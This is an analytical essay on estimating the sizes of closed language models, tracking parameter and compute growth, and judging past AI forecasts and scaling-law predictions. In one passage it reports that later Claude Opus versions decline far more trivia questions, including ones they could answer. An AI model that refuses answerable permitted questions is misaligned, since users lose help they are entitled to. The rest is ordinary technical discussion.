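OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their leading models, so figures for those models are estimates. Alan Thompson, who maintains a large table of models, says that when he lists a model at 2 trillion parameters, the true number is probably between 1 and 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion if his estimate is off by a factor of two. To check his figure of 200 billion for OpenAI's o1, he cites an estimate by Erdil, but Erdil made that estimate for GPT-4o.

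In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to infer a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model can compute the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to store the year a little-known bridge opened. Earlier experiments suggest that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so recalling more obscure facts should require more parameters, however efficiently the model reasons.

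Li wrote 1,400 questions with the help of language models and public databases and sorted them into seven levels of difficulty. The questions ask, for example, when a museum opened or which field a computer scientist works in. He then tested open-weight models of known size and fitted a line:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. For a closed model, Li measures the score and solves for the number of parameters. In mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41), so the method estimates total parameters.

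Because the score depends on the logarithm of model size, an error of five percentage points in the score is enough to double the estimate. The method can also underestimate the size of a model that declines to answer questions it could get right. Li's estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus, without extended reasoning, fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. He does not believe that the models shrank this way, because the later versions refuse to answer far more often.

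In April 2026, the first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, found two serious problems with that figure. One was in the scoring. The test deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that often guessed could score below zero at a given level of difficulty. Li wrote that such scores stayed negative, but his program raised them to zero.

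Small models guess wrongly more often than large ones, so raising their negative scores to zero understated the gap between them. On the line fitted to these adjusted scores, a score 10 points higher implied a model 4.8 times as large. With the negative scores restored, it implied a model only 2.3 times as large, so the size estimates for the highest-scoring models fell sharply.

The replication also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, most of them difficult ones. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two well-cited researchers. After both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. The replication presents this number as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as the model's true size.

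Li replied that he had produced the paper, data and code with AI agents in about four days and had published them too early. He tried other reasonable settings and got estimates for GPT-5.5 between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion parameters. The current version of the paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 doubtful questions and reports ranges. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That range may be too narrow, since only two of the 93 models used to fit the line have more than about a trillion parameters.

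Li's parameter estimates for two Grok models are within a factor of two of the figures implied by the reports about xAI's models. Li estimates 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, compared with 3 trillion from the reports, and 0.69 trillion for the later Grok 4.20, compared with 0.5 trillion. The comparison is rough, and the 0.5 trillion figure may refer to a different version of Grok.

Li's results are less clear about the shrinking of models in 2023–24. GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent and GPT-4o 65.4 percent, which on Li's line suggests that GPT-4o was 37 percent smaller. Erdil's figures imply a reduction of almost 90 percent. The uncertainty in Li's method is wide enough to allow either figure.

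### Growth compared with Moore's law

GPT-3 and Kimi K3 both have published sizes, which makes them a better pair for measuring growth than two closed models. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, 74 months later:

2.8 trillion / 175 billion = 16, or four doublings

74 months / 4 = 18.5 months per doubling

From 2020 to 2026, total parameters grew faster than the 24-month version of Moore's law, which would have given a model of about 1.5 trillion parameters. They grew at almost the same rate as the popular 18-month version. Active parameters, the ones each token passes through, fell by 41 percent, from 175 billion in OpenAI's 2020 model to 104 billion in 2026.

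| From | To | Growth in total parameters | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | GPT-3 (2020) | 1,500-fold | 2.3 months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023), estimated size | 10-fold | 10 months |
| GPT-4 (2023), estimated size | Kimi K3 (2026) | 1.6-fold | 63 months |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Kimi K3 (2026) | 16-fold | 18.5 months |

The average doubling time of 18.5 months since GPT-3 combines very fast growth up to GPT-4, several years with little or no growth, and a recent increase. It also leaves out closed models that may be larger than Kimi K3. If xAI released its 10-trillion-parameter model at the end of 2026, the average would fall to 13.5 months.

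Training compute grew much faster than model size. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 20,000-fold in 74 months. If developers had started from GPT-3 and divided this growth equally between parameters and data, they would now be training dense models with about 25 trillion parameters. GPT-3 was too large for its data according to Hoffmann's law, so developers used part of the later compute to correct that imbalance. They used much of the rest for reinforcement learning and for training on more tokens than is optimal under the law.

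The research firm Omdia reports much slower growth. It found that parameter counts in frontier models grew more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021 but have risen by only about 5 percent a year since, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026). At that rate, model size takes about 14 years to double.

That rate can't describe growth in total parameters from GPT-3's size, since it would give only about 220 billion parameters in 2026. The rate makes more sense if Omdia started with the largest MoE models of 2021. Villalobos and colleagues' data, which end in 2022, include a model with about 2 trillion parameters. At 5 percent a year, that would grow to 2.6 trillion in five years, close to the size of Kimi K3. Omdia may also have averaged over several leading models, in which case the smaller ones of 2023 and 2024 would have lowered the growth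 rate.

Both readings make growth look slow partly because the early MoE models were large for their time. GShard and Switch had many parameters but used little compute for their size, and they were not the strongest language models of their day. MT-NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters from October 2021, is a more typical starting point for that year's leading models. From MT-NLG to Kimi K3, total parameters grew 5.3-fold in 57 months, or 42 percent a year. At that rate they double every 24 months, the same as in Moore's law.

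## How well do these trends forecast AI progress?

Computer speed, network size and training compute have all grown steadily enough to extrapolate for years at a time. Forecasting AI progress from these trends also requires an estimate of how much speed, size or compute a given ability needs. Several well-known forecasts based that estimate on the human brain.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

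In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, whose work resembles that of a robot's vision program. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching it would take

10⁶ points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec scaled up his retina figure and estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. He also assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, for a total of 100 terabytes. Extrapolating from past prices, he expected cheap machines to reach this level in the 2020s. He thought AI programs would follow closely, because they had tended to improve as fast as researchers'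 hardware did.

Moravec's forecast of speed was accurate. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video-game graphics card that went on sale for $1,599 in 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ floating-point operations a second. But it has only 24 gigabytes of memory, about 1/4,000 of what he thought necessary.

The factor of 100,000 is the weak step. It holds only if the rest of the brain computes as much per cubic centimeter as the retina, and if programs could do the brain's other work as efficiently as they find edges. In 1998 nobody had programs for most of that work. Moravec's figure is also for running a brain and leaves out the computation needed to train one. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in twenty years. Training GPT-3 took five times as many, yet GPT-3 was far from matching a human adult.

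### Counting neurons

Goodfellow and colleagues found that the number of units in neural networks doubled every 2.4 years, a trend that would bring networks to the human neuron count in the 2050s. The trend has held up fairly well so far if we count the inner units of feed-forward blocks. GPT-3 had 4.7 million of these (49,152 in each of 96 layers), while the trend from AlexNet gives 6.5 million for 2020. For 2026 the trend gives about 37 million. Kimi K3's selectable experts contain 253 million units, but each token passes through only 4.5 million of them.

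However, AlexNet's total of 650,000 counts a feature detector once for every position in the image. A transformer also applies its units at every position in a text. By the same method, GPT-3 had 9.7 billion units when it processed 2,048 tokens, and Kimi K3 has more units than the brain's 10¹¹ neurons when it processes about 22,000 tokens. So whether networks reached the human neuron count years ago or won't for decades depends on how their units are counted, which has no bearing on what they can do.

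Equating a unit with a neuron is doubtful. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that biological neurons may compute more complicated functions than artificial ones. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, and needed five to eight layers to do it well. If one neuron is equivalent to 1,000 units, the projected date in the 2050s becomes about ten doublings, or 24 years, later.

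### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy used a more elaborate method to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much training compute this would take with the methods of 2020, then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow.

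The estimates of compute came from several comparisons with biology, or anchors. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person's first thirty years take about 10²⁴. At the other extreme, Cotra put the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹. Her main anchors lay in between and assumed a neural network that does somewhat more computing per second than a brain:

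training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8

Here F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, P is its number of parameters, and K is a constant based on how much data existing networks needed. H, the horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network improved it. Feedback on predicting the next word comes almost at once, while feedback on running a company may take years. Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 10⁹ seconds, so uncertainty about H alone can change the answer by nine orders of magnitude.

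Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and arrived at a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI that automates AI research would be enough to transform the world.

The figure of 10¹⁵ is based on synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, each passes on roughly one signal a second or fewer, and each signal might be equivalent to anywhere from one to 100 operations. Cotra's median network had about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, or roughly one per synapse.

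There is some support for equating parameters with synapses. One study of synapse sizes in rats estimated that a synapse can store about 4.7 bits, not far from the 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge that language models store per parameter. But brains and language models learn very differently. A child may hear 100 million words by the age of ten, while Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a brain must learn far more from each word. A parameter's value also depends on more than storage, since models with the same number of parameters can have very different abilities.

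Models passed the lowest anchor, 10²⁴ operations, by 2022 without transforming the world, so that much compute is not enough by itself. But Kimi K3 handles long programming tasks with about 1 percent of Cotra's median number of parameters. Her projections for chips and algorithms also look slow. She assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years, but Epoch AI has measured a doubling time of 1.7 years since 2023. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, but the 15-fold saving that Patel and Han found over six years implies a halving about every 18 months. Both errors would make the forecast too late. However, the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, and compute would take 24 years to cross that range even if it grew 5-fold a year, so the record so far rules out little.

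### From parameters to compute to capability scores

Parameter counts fell out of favor with forecasters because they are a poor way to compare models from different developers. Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B, for example, were released three weeks apart in September 2023, and Falcon-180B was about 25 times as large. In Epoch AI's data, both score about 112 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

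Later models can also outscore earlier ones of about the same size. LLaMA-33B scored 107 in February 2023, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 142 in April 2026, about the same as o1, OpenAI's leading model at the end of 2024. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, both LLaMA-33B and Gemma 4 31B fit on the graphics card that met Moravec's speed target. Hardware that fast was on sale in late 2022, but a model that fit on it and scored 142 took about three and a half more years.

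Training compute predicts performance better than parameter count does because it depends on both model size and the amount of training data. Planners can also use it to estimate how many chips and how much power a model will need, which they can't do with a capability score. Parameter count is still the right measure for calculating how much memory a model takes up.

But the amount of compute doesn't reflect improvements in how developers use it. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133. Less than a month later, DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 from it using reinforcement learning and relatively little extra compute. R1 has the same number of parameters but scores 140.

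That kind of training changed the overall trend. The best scores rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Among reasoning models, which began with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, they have risen by 14 points a year. Extending the older trend to June 2026 gives a best score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162. Forecasters could not have predicted this change from training compute, which grew steadily.

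Trends in composite scores are good for short-range forecasts as long as the way models are trained doesn't change. Extending the newer trend, Epoch AI expects a record-setting model at the start of 2027 to score about 170, with a 90 percent range from 166 to 176. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September, twelve weeks after its release, but there was a longer gap between records in early 2025. The index also doesn't show what a model that scores 170 will be able to do in practice, because its points measure performance on benchmarks and don't correspond to any particular job or skill.

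### What scaling laws can and cannot forecast

Scaling laws work best for predicting the quantity they were fitted to, the loss. Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It could also predict the share of certain programming problems that GPT-4 would solve. Other abilities were harder to predict. Larger models had been doing worse on a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds and ignore its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

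A smooth improvement in loss can produce a sudden jump in a test score. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right is p, and the tokens are independent, then

chance of a correct answer = p¹⁰

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score rises from 0.1 to 11 percent, and at 0.95 it reaches 60 percent. Someone tracking only the score would see almost no progress for a long time, then rapid gains. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many apparently sudden abilities arise in this way and look gradual under a different measure. This helps explain jumps after they happen but is less useful for predicting them, because users usually need the whole answer to be right, and small errors in forecasting p can produce large errors in the predicted score.

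Averaging over many tasks smooths out these jumps. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested this by hiding results for larger models and predicting them from smaller ones. For models with ten times the compute, the predicted average on a set of difficult tasks was off by 6 percentage points. The typical error for a single task was 18 points, which is better than guessing.

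A scaling law relates loss to compute, so predicting dates also requires assumptions about budgets, chips and construction, which can be wrong. For example, extrapolating the compute trend that ended with AlphaGo Zero overestimates the largest training run of 2020 by a factor of several hundred.

### The Marin prediction

Marin, a project that develops language models in public, offered an unusually clean test of forecasting in 2026. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), from Open Athena, the nonprofit behind the project, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and 18 trillion tokens of training data. Training it would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3. Open Athena published a predicted score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text from many sources. It based the prediction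 on runs 300 times smaller. Pretraining was due to end on 1 December.

The Marin 535B-A23B run ended on 5 November (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). Two months earlier, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the run was matching the team's predictions. That early report is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a final Paloma score.

The earlier forecasts were accurate. Scaling laws fitted to Marin's series of dense models predicted loss at 300 times the compute to within 0.2 percent, and two mixture-of-experts runs finished within 1 percent of their target loss. These errors are larger than they sound because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Under the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, lowering the loss of a model like Chinchilla by 1 percent takes about twice the compute, and lowering it by 0.2 percent takes about 15 percent more.

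Such accuracy also took preparation. An earlier Marin model with 32 billion parameters had started training with hastily chosen settings, and spikes in its loss forced the team to change its design partway through. Before the 2026 run, Dial looked for hidden problems of this kind. In one small test model, the largest jump in the gradient for the table that converts tokens into numbers was about 6 times the median. Raising that table's learning rate by 20 percent increased the ratio to 60, and raising it by 40 percent increased it to 700. A law fitted to stable runs doesn't predict such jumps, so the team kept the new design close to ones that had already trained stably.

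The public forecast was also easier to meet than it may seem. Open Athena called it a lower bound on performance because the team planned to improve the model during training. The team changed the data mix partway through and extended the length of text the model could process. A better score than predicted could therefore reflect those changes, so only a worse score would clearly have counted against the scaling law.

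### The case that growth must slow

In 2020 Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues argued that deep learning was approaching its computational limits. Their theoretical argument starts from the statistical rule that halving an error typically takes four times as much data. If the number of parameters has to grow along with the data, compute grows with the square of the data, so halving the error takes at least 2⁴ = 16 times the compute. In the published results they collected for image classification, compute had grown even faster, with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error would take about 500 times as much. In 2021 they calculated that reducing the error on ImageNet to 5 percent would cost $100 billion.

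That particular forecast is hard to check. The best classifiers of 2022 still had an error of about 9 percent, but by then researchers had found that about 6 percent of the test labels were wrong, and the field had shifted its attention to language models. The general point has held up. By Hoffmann's corrected formula, halving the part of the loss that a developer can still remove takes about 50 times the compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year, that takes nearly two and a half years, and each further halving requires another 50-fold increase.

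Sara Hooker, who used to lead Cohere's research laboratory, argues that the link between compute and performance has become unreliable, and that small recent models often beat much larger older ones. Her examples include Cohere's 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, which outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. The capabilities index has similar cases, such as Llama 3-8B, which scores 116, more than Falcon-180B, with about a fifth of the training compute used for Falcon-180B.

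Hooker also sees diminishing returns to size, and the index supports this for models built in the same way, such as the six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder that Alibaba released in 2024.

| Parameters | Score | Points gained per doubling in size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 87.3 | |
| 1.5 billion | 102.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 billion | 107.2 | 4.9 |
| 7 billion | 112.7 | 4.5 |
| 14 billion | 116.1 | 3.3 |
| 32 billion | 119.2 | 2.6 |

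In the Llama 3.1 family, scores rose 3.2 points per doubling of parameters from 8 to 70 billion, and 1.4 points per doubling from 70 to 405 billion. The scores are uncertain by several points, and a point near the top of the scale may represent more progress than one near the bottom. But if leading models gained only 1.4 points from each doubling of compute, 5-fold yearly growth in compute would add only about 3 points a year, and most of the recent rise of 14 points a year would have come from something other than compute growth.

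Better methods are one candidate. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute. The training run reportedly cost about $0.5 million and used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3. This fits Hooker's view that large budgets are no longer the main source of progress. Yet Magic then ran the same recipe with ten times the compute and got clearly better results. Efficient methods can make extra compute more worthwhile, which gives developers a reason to keep buying it.

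Developers may run short of money before that reason stops applying. If training costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found, a developer that spent $1 billion on a training run in 2026 would have to spend $150 billion on its successor in 2030.

### The case for growth through 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined which physical constraints could stop the growth of training runs before 2030 and estimated the largest run each would allow.

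| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Latency | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Power was the tightest limit, but it still allowed a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. These are middle estimates from ranges that span at least one order of magnitude. Epoch AI also assumed that companies would be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, so its analysis covers feasibility and does not answer Hooker's objection.

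A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, split between model size and data according to Hoffmann's law, would train a dense model with about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. That many tokens is two to three times the usable stock of human text, so the data estimate depends on images, video and model-generated text, whose value for training is much less certain.

Latency matters because training steps have to run one after another. Marin's 80-day training run processed 46.1 million tokens per step and took about 390,000 steps, or one every 18 seconds. With steps of the same size, 820 trillion tokens would take nearly 18 million steps. Finishing in 100 days would require two steps a second, and in each step signals have to cross every layer of the network in both directions. Developers can avoid this by using more tokens per step, but beyond a certain point larger steps stop making training more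 efficient.

By late 2026, data center construction was broadly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, but slower than the growth in training compute. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At 40 percent utilization, it could carry out about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would mean the capacity of the largest site had grown about 2.2-fold a year. If training runs kept growing 5-fold a year, they would have to last longer or spread over several sites.

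Even the slower pace could be enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Such a run would need about 15 million H100-equivalents, or four times Hyperion's size, if it lasted 200 days and used 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast. A site growing 2.2-fold a year from Hyperion's size would have about 25 million by the middle of 2030. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, so companies would have to commit to such a site by 2028.

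The schedule for training runs is tighter. If the first run of 10²⁷ FLOP comes in mid-2027, training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. That is close to the rate since 2020, but the capacity of new chips sold is growing only 2.5-fold a year.
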